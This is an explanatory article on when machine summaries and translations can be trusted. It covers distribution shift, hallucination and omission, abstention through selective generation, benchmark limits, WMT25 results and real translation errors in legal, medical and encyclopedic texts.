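# When to trust machine summaries and translations in real use

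## What does it mean to trust a generated summary or translation?

In automatic summarization and machine translation, a program reads one text and writes another that should carry the same content in fewer words or in another language. Most current systems do this with language models, which are neural networks that learn from large collections of text to predict the next word. Researchers test these models on curated datasets, but once companies release them, people use them on contracts, chat logs, hospital letters and anything else they want to understand. Google Translate alone handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users, according to company figures in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, a 2026 Swedish news article from Realtid.

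Trusting a generated summary or translation means acting on it without checking it against the source. Often the user has no way to check. Someone who needs a translation may not know the source language, and someone who asks for a summary wants to avoid reading the whole text. People seem to be careful about when they rely on these tools. A 2022 survey of 1,200 people, cited in a University of Edinburgh article, found that they mostly used machine translation where little was at stake. Only about 2% of their translations involved settings such as a conversation with a healthcare worker or the police. They are less careful with the text itself. The same article notes that users tend to trust translations that are easy to understand, even misleading ones.

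If readers can't check an output themselves, the service provider has to do some of the checking. One option is abstention, which means withholding an output that is likely to be bad. Whether abstention makes a service safer depends on how the models produce text and what errors they make.

### How the models write

A conditional language model generates an output text from a given input text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it adds them one at a time. Call the source x and the output y, with tokens y₁ to yₙ. The probability that the model assigns to the whole output is a product with one factor for each step:

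p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Each factor is the probability of the next token given the source and all the tokens before it. During training, those earlier tokens come from a human-made summary or translation. In use, the model continues from its own earlier tokens, including any wrong ones.

A greengrocer's sign in French reads "L'avocat est mûr." The noun means either "avocado" or "lawyer", and the adjective means either "ripe" or "mature". Leaving aside "the" and "is", a model translates the sentence in two steps, first the noun and then the adjective. A model trained mostly on court documents might assign a probability of 0.8 to "lawyer" and 0.2 to "avocado". It might then assign 0.6 to "mature" after "lawyer", and 0.9 to "ripe" after "avocado". "The lawyer is mature" would have a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and "The avocado is ripe" 0.2 × 0.9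 = 0.18, so the customer would read that the lawyer is mature. The first error produces the second, because "mature" is the sensible word to follow "lawyer", and the wrong translation therefore reads smoothly.

Many systems reduce this problem with beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and compares the products of their token probabilities at the end. It would help if the first step were close. With probabilities of 0.55 for "lawyer" and 0.45 for "avocado", a system that always takes the most likely next token would still wrongly choose "lawyer", but the full products would be 0.33 for "lawyer" and 0.405 for "avocado", so beam search would find "avocado". Beam search does not help the court-trained model, whose probabilities favour the wrong sentence as a whole.

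Not every early error spreads like this; a wrong date in the first line of a summary may leave the rest intact. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, argue that errors spread and grow as a model generates text step by step. This would make unfamiliar input more dangerous for these models than for classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. They infer this from how the models work and do not measure how often it happens. Their other reason, which is easier to verify, is that generated text can be wrong in far more ways. A classifier with ten labels has nine possible wrong answers, while a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10⁸⁹ sequences of twenty tokens, hardly any of which translate the sentence at hand.

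Perplexity, the easiest measure of a model's confidence to compute, comes from the same product. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, or equivalently one divided by the geometric mean of the factors. It is low when the model assigns the wording a high probability. The court-trained model gives the wrong translation, about the lawyer, a perplexity of 1.44, lower than the 2.36 it gives the correct one, about the avocado.

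### Familiar and unfamiliar input

The fault in that example is a mismatch between the model and the text. Evaluation in machine learning usually assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under this assumption, a good score on unseen test data is, apart from chance, a fair forecast of how the model will do later. Without it, there is no basis for that forecast. Ren and colleagues cite an image classifier that finds cows with high accuracy in its own test set but confidently misses a cow against an unfamiliar background.

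A model's training distribution is the mix of text its training examples came from. An input unlike that text is out-of-distribution (OOD). It is near-OOD if the difference is modest and far-OOD if it is large. For a model trained to summarize BBC news, an article from another publisher is near-OOD and a transcript of friends chatting is far-OOD. There is no sharp line between near-OOD and far-OOD.

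*"Human parity" in machine translation* (2018), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, discussed whether a claim of human-level translation quality on news text would apply to other kinds of text. It predicted that a system would need substantial new training for each of conversational transcripts, novels, contracts and scientific papers, because they would bring new vocabulary, constructions and concepts. Models have since learned from far more varied text, so the prediction may be too pessimistic for current ones. Still, good results on news text don't show how well a system translates other material.

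Language Log's *Knowing when you don't know*, from 2021, describes an easily staged far-OOD case in which three commercial speech recognition systems set to English received a spoken French sentence. None of them flagged a problem. Google's transcript began "Recovering a pavoni to sell Breezy Novi Community". The example is old and involves speech recognition rather than translation, but it matters for any such service because, as the post observes, language identification was already very good at the time. It could have detected the mismatch, but nobody had connected it to the transcriber.

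Distance from the training data is a reason to suspect an output, but the output may still be good. A model trained on news may translate a page of a novel well, and it may botch a sentence from a news story.

### Fluent and faithful

A fluent text reads like the work of a competent writer. A faithful summary or translation agrees with its source, without additions, distortions or omissions that change the meaning. The two properties come apart easily. Imagine this notice:

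"The water company has lifted its warning. From Monday, households can drink tap water again, except on Mill Lane, where residents must keep boiling it."

Here are three possible summaries:

- "Residents can drink tap water again from Monday, but Mill Lane must still boil it."
- "From Monday, tap water is safe again in Mill Lane only."
- "Tap water is safe again from Monday."

All the summaries are in good English, but only the one that tells Mill Lane to keep boiling is faithful. The summary with "only" in it reverses the advice. This is a hallucination, the usual term for fluent content that is false or that the source does not support. The shortest summary invents nothing, so a checker that looked only for unsupported statements might well pass it. But a reader in Mill Lane would conclude from either summary that the water is safe to drink without boiling, and would drink it.

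Professional translators see the same problem in real texts. Realtid reports two cases. In a legal document, the French phrase "Madame X, épouse Y" (Mrs X, wife of Y) came out as a statement that X is marrying Y. In a medical text, the Greek letter μ, for "micro", became "milli", which makes a dose a thousand times too high. Clumsy wording used to warn readers of possible errors. Carol Bereuter, the medical translator who saw the second error, thinks better systems have made such mistakes harder to find because the sentences around them now sound natural.

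How much translation errors matter depends on the use. The Open Knowledge Association, a Swiss non-profit that uses AI to translate Wikipedia articles, studied 119 articles and 1,068 hours of translators' work. Realtid reports that the translators changed 27% of the machine's text before publication. Three out of four corrections fixed errors the AI had introduced, and 5 to 6% of those errors altered the meaning of the original. Most of the errors were therefore minor, but the organisation's founder, John Zimmerman, still concluded that the texts needed review before publication, which seems right for an encyclopedia. He thinks unchecked machine translation is often the right choice for internal documents and product lists.

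Researchers who compare thousands of outputs need a numerical measure of quality, and three are common in this field. ROUGE counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. BLEURT is a neural network that rates a translation against a human reference, with scores usually between 0 and 1. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations, and one version of it needs no reference. Predicting a translation's quality without a reference is called quality estimation. This matters for a live service, which has no human reference to compare its output with.

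None of these numbers is the same as faithfulness, and ROUGE can be badly wrong. Suppose the human reference for the notice reads "Tap water is safe again from Monday, except in Mill Lane." ROUGE-1 compares single words; in its common form, it is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined word count of the two texts. The faithful summary shares 7 words with the reference and scores 0.54. The summary without the exception scores 0.78. The one that reverses the advice shares 10 of its 11 words and scores 0.91. The example is contrived, and ROUGE does better than this over a large dataset. But a system with a high average benchmark score can still produce individual summaries that would make a reader ill.

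### The option of giving no answer

François Yvon, a research director at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, has previously worked on machine translation, according to his Sorbonne University staff profile, *YVON François*. Realtid reports that he told the BBC in 2026 that the real breakthrough in translation will come only when systems can also flag uncertain output. He doubts that the technology can become fully reliable while it rests on probabilities, because a translation that is probably right can still be wrong. The lawyer on the greengrocer's sign is a small example. He expects the next step to be systems in which several models check one another. A Bengali article from Bigganchinta on whether translation will still need people includes the same remark and describes a system in which one model translates, another looks for errors and a third writes a corrected version.

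The idea of a machine that may decline to answer is much older than language models and is usually traced to Chi-Keung Chow's *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957). A program that reads handwritten digits can answer with one of the ten digits or with "reject", which sends a doubtful character to a human clerk. Chow worked out when rejecting is better than guessing. Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv brought this reject option to modern neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Ren and colleagues extended it to summaries and translations as selective generation, in which the system shows a text only if its predicted quality is high enough. They note that in practice, abstaining may mean hiding the text or switching off the feature.

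A system that withholds some outputs can be measured by its coverage, the share of requests for which it shows an output, and its selective risk, the error rate among the outputs it shows. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests and its model produces 100 bad translations. If a rule withholds 200 outputs, 70 of them bad, coverage is 80%. Users see 800 translations, 30 of them bad, so the selective risk falls from 10% to 3.75%. The rule also withholds 130 good translations. Withholding 200 outputs at random would catch about 20 bad ones and leave the risk at about 10%, so the improvement comes entirely from how well the rule ranks the outputs.

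That ranking comes from a confidence score, which is any number computed for an input or output that should rank how likely the output is to be good. Perplexity is one example. Two statistics measure how well a score ranks. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the score correctly orders two random examples, one from each of two groups, such as familiar and unfamiliar inputs. An AUROC of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, such as rankings by confidence and by human judgement, from −1 for complete reversal to 1 for identity. A tau of 0.3 is fairly weak. If there are no ties, it means the two rankings order 65% of all pairs the same way, where chance would give 50%.

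Trust is harder to assess for generated text than for predicted digits. A digit is right or wrong, but a translation may have one bad clause among forty good ones, so someone has to decide how bad a translation must be to count as wrong. A model may also split its probability among a dozen equally good renderings, so each one gets a low probability and looks doubtful.

### The argument for safety

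Providers of risky technology, in nuclear power and rail transport for example, often have to present a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The statement of use matters here, since a selective risk of 3.75% may be tolerable for restaurant menus and is surely not for dosage instructions. A safety case that relies on abstention rests on five premises:

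1. Users will send inputs that differ from the training data.
2. The quality of the outputs will fall on some of those inputs.
3. A score can pick out the bad outputs.
4. A threshold on that score can limit the errors shown, at a coverage that leaves the service useful.
5. What replaces a withheld output is better than the error would have been.

The premises about inputs and quality explain why a provider should want abstention, but they also complicate the rest of the argument. The provider uses examples to choose a score and set a threshold. If users send text unlike those examples, the shift that makes the translations worse may also make the score unreliable, in which case the rule fails on the inputs it was introduced for. Evidence that a score works on familiar text is therefore not enough. The argument also requires useful coverage, because any provider can reach zero errors by showing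 nothing.

The premise about replacement concerns people as much as models. Suppose the service correctly withholds the summary that omits the Mill Lane exception. If it shows the original three-sentence notice instead, the reader will find the exception in the last sentence. The reader may ask a neighbour from another street if the service shows only an empty box.

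## Why do users send inputs unlike the training data?

Providers of public translation and summarization services have little control over what people paste into them. They can limit the length of a text and the choice of languages, but users can still enter a landlord's letter, a page of a thriller or a table of blood test results. In a large service, even rare kinds of text add up. Google Translate handles a trillion words a month, so if one in ten thousand came from text that it translates badly, that would be 100 million words a month.

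Training data come from whatever text already exists in the right form. A specialised translation model learns from texts that somebody has already translated. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on the best-known annual comparison of translation systems, held at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). It lists the collections that the organisers recommended for training, including European Parliament debates, United Nations documents, news commentary and subtitles. Nobody translates landlords' letters in such numbers. Summarization has the same problem. News articles often come with a sentence that sums them up, but hardly anybody writes a summary of a family's group chat. People turn to a machine mostly when no human version exists, so they tend to send the kinds of text that the model had the least chance to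 learn from.

### The kinds of shift

A change of topic brings new words and new senses of familiar words. The English word "bishop" is "évêque" in French if it refers to a clergyman and "fou" if it refers to a chess piece. A model trained on church news may use "évêque" for the chess piece.

Where a text puts its main point depends on its genre. News reports put it first, so a summarizer trained on them can do well by relying on the opening sentences. In a group chat, the opening lines are often greetings, and important details can come much later. If four friends agree to meet on Saturday and one of them moves the meeting to Sunday in the last message, a summarizer that relies on the earlier messages will give the wrong day.

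Users also spell inconsistently in informal writing. One of the WMT25 test collections, taken from Reddit, contains "mooooorreeee" for "more", along with misspellings, missing vowels and improvised abbreviations. A human reader recognises the stretched word at once. A model usually has a single token for "more", but the stretched version is split into fragments that rarely appear together in the training data.

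A user who selects "German" may also paste Swiss German, which has no standard spelling, and many bilingual people switch languages in the middle of a message. Even within English, "to table a proposal" means to put it forward in Britain and to shelve it in the United States, so a model trained mostly on American minutes could report that a British committee shelved a proposal when it had put it forward.

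Length matters because a model trained on single sentences was never trained to use the previous page to identify who "she" is. At WMT25, the organisers asked general-purpose language models to translate whole documents, and switched to single paragraphs when a model failed to translate a document with its paragraph breaks intact. GPT-4.1 translated 97.1% of the material as whole documents, Claude 4 translated 67.5% and the small Llama 3.1 8B translated 27.1%. Layout matters too, and it can be lost before the text reaches the model. If a user copies a table of drug doses from a PDF and loses the columns, the model has to guess which dose goes with which drug.

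Some inputs differ from the training data only because time has passed. For example, an article may mention "the prime minister" without a name, after a new one has taken office since the model was trained. A summary that adds the name may then add the wrong one.

Users also paste several texts as if they were one, such as an e-mail with the earlier replies underneath, or a web page with its cookie notice and the headlines of other stories. Ren and colleagues show a news article from the web with tweets and emojis in the middle. Each part may resemble the training data even when the combination does not. If someone arranges a meeting in the oldest e-mail of a chain and cancels it in the newest, a summary of the whole chain can easily include the meeting as if it were still on.

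In practice, these differences occur together. A forum post about a new games console combines an unusual topic, odd spelling and recent events, and the user may well have copied the replies too.

### Why a benchmark score does not reveal them

Researchers often build a benchmark by collecting texts from one source and setting some aside for testing. XSum, a widely used summarization dataset, consists of BBC articles with short summaries, usually one sentence long. Its training and test articles share a publisher, a house style and much of their subject matter. A score on the test articles therefore measures how well a model summarizes more BBC articles. Quirks the model has picked up from BBC pages may even improve its score.

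A model's average error rate depends on the mix of texts it receives. Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of news articles and 40% of chats. Its error rate on a benchmark made only of news is 5%. If users send 70% news and 30% chats, the same model's error rate in use is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40% = 15.5%, about three times as high. A benchmark with both kinds of text would reveal the weakness on chats if someone checked the chats separately. Its average would still predict the error rate in use poorly unless its mix matched what users send.

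Benchmarks have become broader. WMT's main task used to be the "News translation task" and now aims to cover many languages, domains and genres, according to the WMT (2026) task page. But people still select the test texts, and they leave out much of the messy input that users paste.

### How far quality fell in 2022

Ren and colleagues measured the effect on models that were typical of their time. Their summarizer was PEGASUS, which its developers had trained on a large amount of web and news text. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned it on XSum, meaning they trained it further on that dataset alone, and then ran it on four kinds of text. For each kind, three paid crowd workers rated 100 summaries from 1 to 5. The researchers divided the median of each summary's three ratings by 5, so scores range from 0.2 to 1.

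| Text | Human rating | ROUGE-1 | Overlap with the BBC training articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC articles | 0.698 | 0.474 | 7.3% |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.624 | 0.226 | 6.2% |
| Reddit stories | 0.450 | 0.140 | 2.8% |
| Chat dialogues | 0.376 | 0.210 | 1.2% |

On the original five-point scale, the average rating falls from about 3.5 for BBC articles to 1.9 for chat dialogues, a drop far too large to be due to chance. The drop from the BBC to CNN and the Daily Mail is only about 0.4 points and, with 100 examples each, could be partly due to chance.

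ROUGE scores are misleading for the same summaries. They fall by half from the BBC articles to the other news articles, while human ratings fall by about a tenth. Much of that drop occurs because the human-written reference summaries in the CNN and Daily Mail dataset have several sentences, while the model had learned to write one. ROUGE scores are also higher for the chat summaries than for the Reddit summaries, but human raters preferred the Reddit summaries. Ren and colleagues therefore relied mainly on human ratings to evaluate summaries.

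The overlap column roughly measures how far each dataset is from the training data. It is the number of distinct word sequences found in both collections divided by the number found in either, averaged over sequences of one to four words. Datasets with less overlap also have lower ratings, but there are only four datasets. Overlap also drops when one collection has much less text than the other, so it may exaggerate how different the short chats are.

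The raters gave a single rating for whether a summary was informative, faithful to the article and written in good English, so a rating of 0.376 could mean that the summaries were empty, false or garbled.

The model failed obviously on a number of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, where its entire summary was "All images are copyrighted." One of these articles was about a man in Kansas City who jumped into a creek to escape the police, and another was about a man in Dorset who found a skull-shaped crisp. Both summaries received a rating of 0.2. Ren and colleagues describe this as a common failure but don't explain where the sentence came from. Presumably the model learned it from BBC picture pages, where such a notice might have appeared in place of a summary. Both articles have photo captions mixed into the text, which may have triggered it. The model's earlier training had included captions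 and news from other publishers, but that didn't prevent the failure after fine-tuning had narrowed its behavior.

The translation experiment used an English-French model trained on the 2015 WMT data. On sentences held out from that data, its average BLEURT score was 0.674. With 1,000 sentence pairs from each source, it scored 0.643 on medical text, 0.588 on IT text, 0.565 on Reddit comments, 0.552 on subtitles and 0.491 on the Koran. But it did better on a set of 2014 news articles than on the held-out sentences, and better still on legal texts, so an unfamiliar source did not always lower the score. The Koran score may understate the model's quality, because human translators of scripture often choose solemn wording, which would lower the score of a plain but correct translation.

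The experiment shows that a model can do well on its own test set and badly on ordinary text such as chats. We can't infer from it how a current service would perform, because few providers would now launch a general summarizer trained to summarize using data from a single broadcaster.

### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web?

Ren and colleagues knew which articles they had used for fine-tuning, so they could say which inputs were out-of-distribution. Current general-purpose models learn from much of the public web, which contains chat logs, Reddit stories and many translations of the Koran, so these kinds of text are probably not new to them. Developers rarely publish the training data, so outsiders usually can't check whether it included a particular document.

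The change affects the method as well as the examples. Ren and colleagues contrasted the narrow training set with a broad sample of web pages, which represented text in general. When a model is trained on the web, its training data differ little from that sample.

"Unlike the training data" can still be a useful description, although it is a matter of degree. The web covers languages very unevenly, so a model may have seen billions of words of English news but almost nothing in Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. A text can also be newer than the training data, or combine familiar elements in an unfamiliar way, as a chain of forwarded emails does. An outsider has to estimate how different a text is from the training data by considering how much similar text is publicly available.

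A provider can more practically compare users' inputs with the examples it used to test the service, even if it can't inspect the training data of a model it bought. If it tested the service on news and users send chats, there is a distribution shift, whatever the model was trained on. This may be the shift that matters most for abstention.

Training on the web also makes benchmarks harder to interpret. If the test texts and their translations are online, the model may have seen the answers. The WMT25 organisers reduced this risk by collecting news articles from February 2025 and commissioning new translations. The top systems did well on these articles, even though the articles were probably newer than much of the systems' training data. This is some evidence that recent events are only a modest problem for translation, where the source supplies the names and facts. A summary that adds background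 from the model's training data would be more likely to get recent events wrong.

### What large models have improved, and what remains

The subtitle of the WMT25 findings is "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Systems had become so good that ordinary texts no longer separated them well, so the organisers looked for difficult ones. They used a model that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it, kept the documents with the worst predictions and removed garbled ones by hand. They did this for news, social media and speech but had too little fiction to be choosy. Human annotators marked the errors in each translation and then gave it a score from 0 to 100. For five of the languages in which a machine translation came first, these are the scores of the best system for translations from English:

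| Into | Fiction | Speech | Social media | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 96.1 | 87.7 | 86.5 | 89.9 |
| Russian | 94.8 | 77.0 | 83.7 | 83.6 |
| Italian | 87.0 | 71.9 | 83.4 | 86.1 |
| Bhojpuri | 98.8 | 88.3 | 95.1 | 95.9 |
| Maasai | 17.5 | 8.7 | 10.9 | 8.8 |

Different people rated each language, so the rows should not be compared closely. Within most rows, the differences between genres are smaller than one might have expected a few years ago. The 2018 Language Log post predicted that novels would need substantial new training, but fiction received the highest scores here. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the English fiction consisted of two chapters of one amateur story, which the organisers had not selected for difficulty. Counting errors may also fail to penalise a translation that is correct but dull. Still, in languages with plenty of text, a change of genre alone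 no longer seems to reduce translation quality much.

Speech was the hardest to translate for most languages. The organisers took clips of 30 to 50 seconds from YouTube videos and transcribed them with speech recognition software. Systems could use the audio, but many probably relied on the transcript, including its mistakes. Kocmi and colleagues think these mistakes probably caused the low scores. People create the same problem when they paste automatic captions into a translator.

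Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs that people evaluated, and in 10 of them it matched or beat professional human translators. It may still have made serious errors. Even the best systems often scored below 90 on individual passages, and weaker ones frequently averaged 60 or less. The professional translation into Icelandic scored 87.5, while Gemini's scored 77.6. The systems date from 2025, and newer models are probably better.

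Specialised topics remain difficult for machine translation, at least in smaller languages. WMT25 included a set of 300 English passages about football, basketball, chess, gymnastics and golf for translation into Icelandic, with 971 uses of technical terms. Its creators concluded that current systems have considerable difficulty with them. The organisers kept such material out of the main test by choosing texts that annotators could judge without specialist knowledge. This is sensible for a general test, but it excludes contracts, patents and medical letters, where users need accuracy most.

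The evidence on informal spelling is harder to interpret. Gemini ranked first for Russian in the human evaluation but thirteenth on the Reddit collection, which contains stretched words and misspellings. The lower rank may reflect a real weakness or a flaw in the automatic metric behind the Reddit ranking. Kocmi and colleagues report that this metric rewarded some systems for copying a stretched word instead of translating it. The result shows at least that nobody can infer performance on such text from the overall ranking.

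Dialects cause larger failures. For Egyptian Arabic, GPT-4.1's translations averaged 77.0, close to the professional translation at 78.5, while Gemini scored 60.6 and Claude 4 scored 55.7. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small system that had ranked first on the automatic metrics, scored 3.2. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and official documents, instead of the dialect. A low score here means that the user did not get the dialect they asked for, but the translation may still be accurate, and an Egyptian reader could probably understand much of it.

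The clearest remaining gap is in languages with little text, but results vary widely among them. The organisers regarded Bhojpuri, spoken in northern India and Nepal, and Maasai as the two lowest-resource languages in the test. In Bhojpuri, Gemini averaged 94.9, ahead of the professional translation at 92.6. In Maasai it averaged 9.8, and Kocmi and colleagues call the translations largely unusable. This is possibly because Bhojpuri is close to Hindi, which is common in the models' training data, while Maasai has no close relative with as much text. The amount of text in a language is therefore only a rough guide to how well a model will handle it.

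The Maasai scores are doubtful. The professional human translation scored only 9.6, and the four annotators barely agreed, so either the translation or the ratings were very poor. Several systems also often wrote Swahili instead of Maasai, a failure that does not depend on the ratings. Many Maasai people speak Swahili, but it belongs to a different language family.

Average results for multilingual models can hide such cases. An abstract in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* reports that the languages in current multilingual datasets tend to make models look better on low-resource languages than they are. The choice of languages can distort a benchmark, just as the choice of publisher can. WMT has since extended its range of languages. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced translation from English into Ladin and Ligurian, two small languages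 of northern Italy, and into Northern Sámi, a language of northern Scandinavia.

A provider can also help a model translate a language it handles poorly. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026) describes a system that does this for eleven languages without further training. For each new text, it uses BM25, a standard keyword search method, to find similar sentences that people have already translated, and gives them to Gemini 2.5 Flash as examples. Among competing systems, its output had the best BLEU score, a measure of shared word sequences, in nine of 19 translation tasks, but this doesn't establish that a reader could rely on the translations. The paper also found that the examples need to match the domain of the text. For many small languages the longest translated text is the Bible, which will be of limited help in translating everyday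 documents such as a landlord's letter.

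## What errors reach users, and does unfamiliar input cause them?

Ratings and benchmark scores show that quality falls on some texts, but not what kinds of mistakes reach users. These can range from a clumsy sentence to a wrong dose that injures someone. The cause of the errors affects how a service can guard against them. If almost all of them came from unfamiliar inputs, the service could look for such inputs, withhold its output on them and trust the rest. If many occur on ordinary text, it also has to check what the model writes.

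### Kinds of error

Imagine this passage in a hospital letter:

"The tablets helped some adults under 60 in a small trial. Mr Hughes should take 50 micrograms a day and stop if he feels dizzy. His wife will collect the tablets."

A summary or translation could get it wrong in several ways:

| Error | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Invention | "Mr Hughes has an appointment in six weeks." |
| Distortion | "Mr Hughes should take a tablet if he feels dizzy." |
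| Omission | "Mr Hughes should take 50 micrograms a day," with nothing about dizziness |
| Overgeneralization | "The tablets help people with this condition." |
| Wrong number or unit | "Mr Hughes should take 50 milligrams a day." |
| Wrong person | "Mr Hughes will collect the tablets." |

The categories overlap, since a wrong unit is also a distortion, but they need different checks. A program that compares only the figures in two texts would miss the milligrams error, because both texts contain "50". A checker can catch the invented appointment by searching the letter for it. An omission leaves nothing in the output to look up. What the output says about the 50 micrograms is true, so the checker has to start from the letter and look for what is missing. Because a summary has to leave things out, someone must also decide which omissions count as errors.

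### Why readers miss them

All the wrong sentences in the table are good English, and 50 milligrams looks like any other dose, so a reader could miss the error. Absurd errors are less dangerous because people notice them. TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* mentions an AI-written police report in which an officer turned into a frog, because the software had picked up the soundtrack of *The Princess and the Frog* in the background.

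Most of an unfaithful text is usually right, so a reader who checks one sentence against the source could easily pick a correct one and miss the errors. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had four small open models summarize news articles and chats. GPT-4o, a much larger model, then marked the words that were inconsistent with the source. In the unfaithful news summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of the four small models, GPT-4o marked only 8 to 12% of the tokens.

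A reader who does not know the source language cannot check a translation against the original. In Context's 2023 report *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases*, Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US think tank, says that errors in asylum seekers' translated papers easily go uncaught because the applicants speak only one language.

Having seen the original doesn't fully protect readers from a wrong summary either. Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno tested this in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026). According to Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, participants watched an animated video of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign. One or two days later, they read a ChatGPT summary of the scene, one sentence per page. Some read an accurate version, and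 others read one that named the wrong sign. When asked to answer from their memory of the video, 83.6% of those who had read the accurate summary named the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read the misleading one.

With 328 participants, such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the gap combines the harm done by the false detail with any help the accurate summary gave. The researchers also chose the false detail themselves, so the experiment measures how readers respond to an error, not how often ChatGPT makes one. Misled participants did about equally well whether they believed the text was written by software (46.3% answered correctly) or by a professional (43.4%), according to TecnoAndroid. Reviewers who read the summary first therefore need to check it against the source itself, because relying on their memory of the source is a weak safeguard.

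### Where an error can come from

Unfamiliar input is only one cause of errors. The source may be ambiguous, like the French word "avocat", which can mean "lawyer" or "avocado". Context that would clarify the source may be lost before the text reaches the model, as when a table loses its columns. A model can also make mistakes on text that is clear, complete and familiar.

To show that unfamiliar input caused an error, we would need to know whether a similar model trained on plenty of such text would have avoided it. We usually can't test this for a single error. An error can also have more than one cause. For example, the court-trained model misread the greengrocer's sign because the noun is ambiguous and because the model was trained on too little text about fruit.

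### Errors on familiar text

News is very familiar text to a model trained on the web, but Huang and colleagues still found unfaithful content in 17% of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 25% of its summaries of BBC articles. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 64% and 70%. Both models summarised articles from the same collections, so the difference must come mainly from the models. GPT-4o labelled the summaries, and it may have missed some errors and flagged others that weren't there. Both Llama models are also far weaker than those behind current commercial services, so these rates are a poor guide to how often most users see errors today.

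More training on the right kind of text doesn't remove these errors. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on faithful summaries of news and chats. In one chat, Pam asks Robert to pick up balloons, and Robert asks her to text him the shop's address. The fine-tuned model still wrote that Robert had agreed to provide the address. The chat is the kind of text the model was trained on and is clear to a human reader, so this looks like an ordinary model error.

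Models also overgeneralize when they summarize text they know well. Uwe Peters of Utrecht University and his colleagues analysed almost 5,000 AI summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full scientific articles, according to Inside Higher Ed's *AI Research Summaries “Exaggerate Findings,” Study Warns* (2025). Older models such as GPT-4 were about 2.6 times as likely as the original abstracts to give a generalized conclusion. GPT-4o was nine times as likely, and Llama 3.3 was 39 times. Anthropic's Claude models did much better than the others. One summary changed the finding that a diabetes drug was "better than placebo" into a statement that it was an effective and safe treatment. The ratios don't show what share of the summaries exaggerated.

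Unfamiliar input is a poor explanation for this pattern, because the newer models exaggerated more even though they had presumably been trained on at least as much scientific writing as the older ones. Demanding faithfulness in the prompt roughly doubled the likelihood of a generalized conclusion compared with simply asking for the main findings. The researchers suspect that developers train models to be helpful in a way that favours simple answers over hedged ones. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the evidence better than unfamiliar input does.

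In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in medical notes that a language model had written from consultation transcripts. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and an omission rate of 3.45%. They classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

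The 1.47% rate is per sentence, not per note. If hallucinations occurred independently, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853³⁰). They probably cluster in difficult notes, which would lower that figure. Consultation transcripts are private and seldom appear online, so unfamiliarity may have contributed to the errors. But changing the prompts and workflow reduced major errors without making the transcripts any more familiar, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole cause.

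### Mistakes in translated encyclopedia articles

The Open Knowledge Association's study of translated Wikipedia articles offers a comparison with familiar input, since Wikipedia is standard training material for language models. Its translators changed 27% of the text, in ten language pairs according to Realtid. That figure overstates the machine's errors, because some of the corrections addressed weaknesses in the original articles. Few of the errors altered the meaning, but without a total count, nobody can work out how many such errors a typical article contained.

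The association requires its translators to review every sentence, but errors still reached Wikipedia. According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, volunteer editors found that a draft about the La Bourdonnaye family of France cited a book page that does not mention the family. An article on the French Senate election of 1879 cited unrelated sources for some paragraphs. The editors did not ban the association's translations, but they agreed to block any of its translators who receives four justified warnings in six months for content that fails verification and then adds more such content.

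It is hard to say how many of these errors a model made. In *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), the association's founder, who writes as 7804j, says that in the most serious case a translator added material that wasn't in the source, with an irrelevant citation. He thinks the AI draft made this bad decision easier to overlook. He also says that editors flagged well under 1% of the 10,000 published articles for problems of this kind. That low rate is reassuring only if editors checked most of the articles, and Ilyas Lebleu, one of the editors, found errors in a spot check of only the first few translations on a list. Unfamiliar input probably doesn't explain errors in encyclopedia articles translated between widely used languages.

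### Ambiguity and lost context

Realtid reports that Ariella Baltié, a legal translator, found "le demandeur" translated as "the requester" in a legal document. The French term can mean a person who requests something or, in a court case, the claimant. The document makes the intended meaning clear, so either the model failed to use the surrounding text or the translation software gave it one sentence at a time.

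The dose that was a thousand times too high, with "micro" changed to "milli", may have been wrong before it was translated. The old Symbol typeface stores the Greek letter μ in the place of an ordinary m, so "50 μg" can become "50 mg" when a document loses its fonts. In that case, a model that wrote "50 milligrams" would have translated its input correctly. It may equally have misread a correct μ, and the translation would look the same either way.

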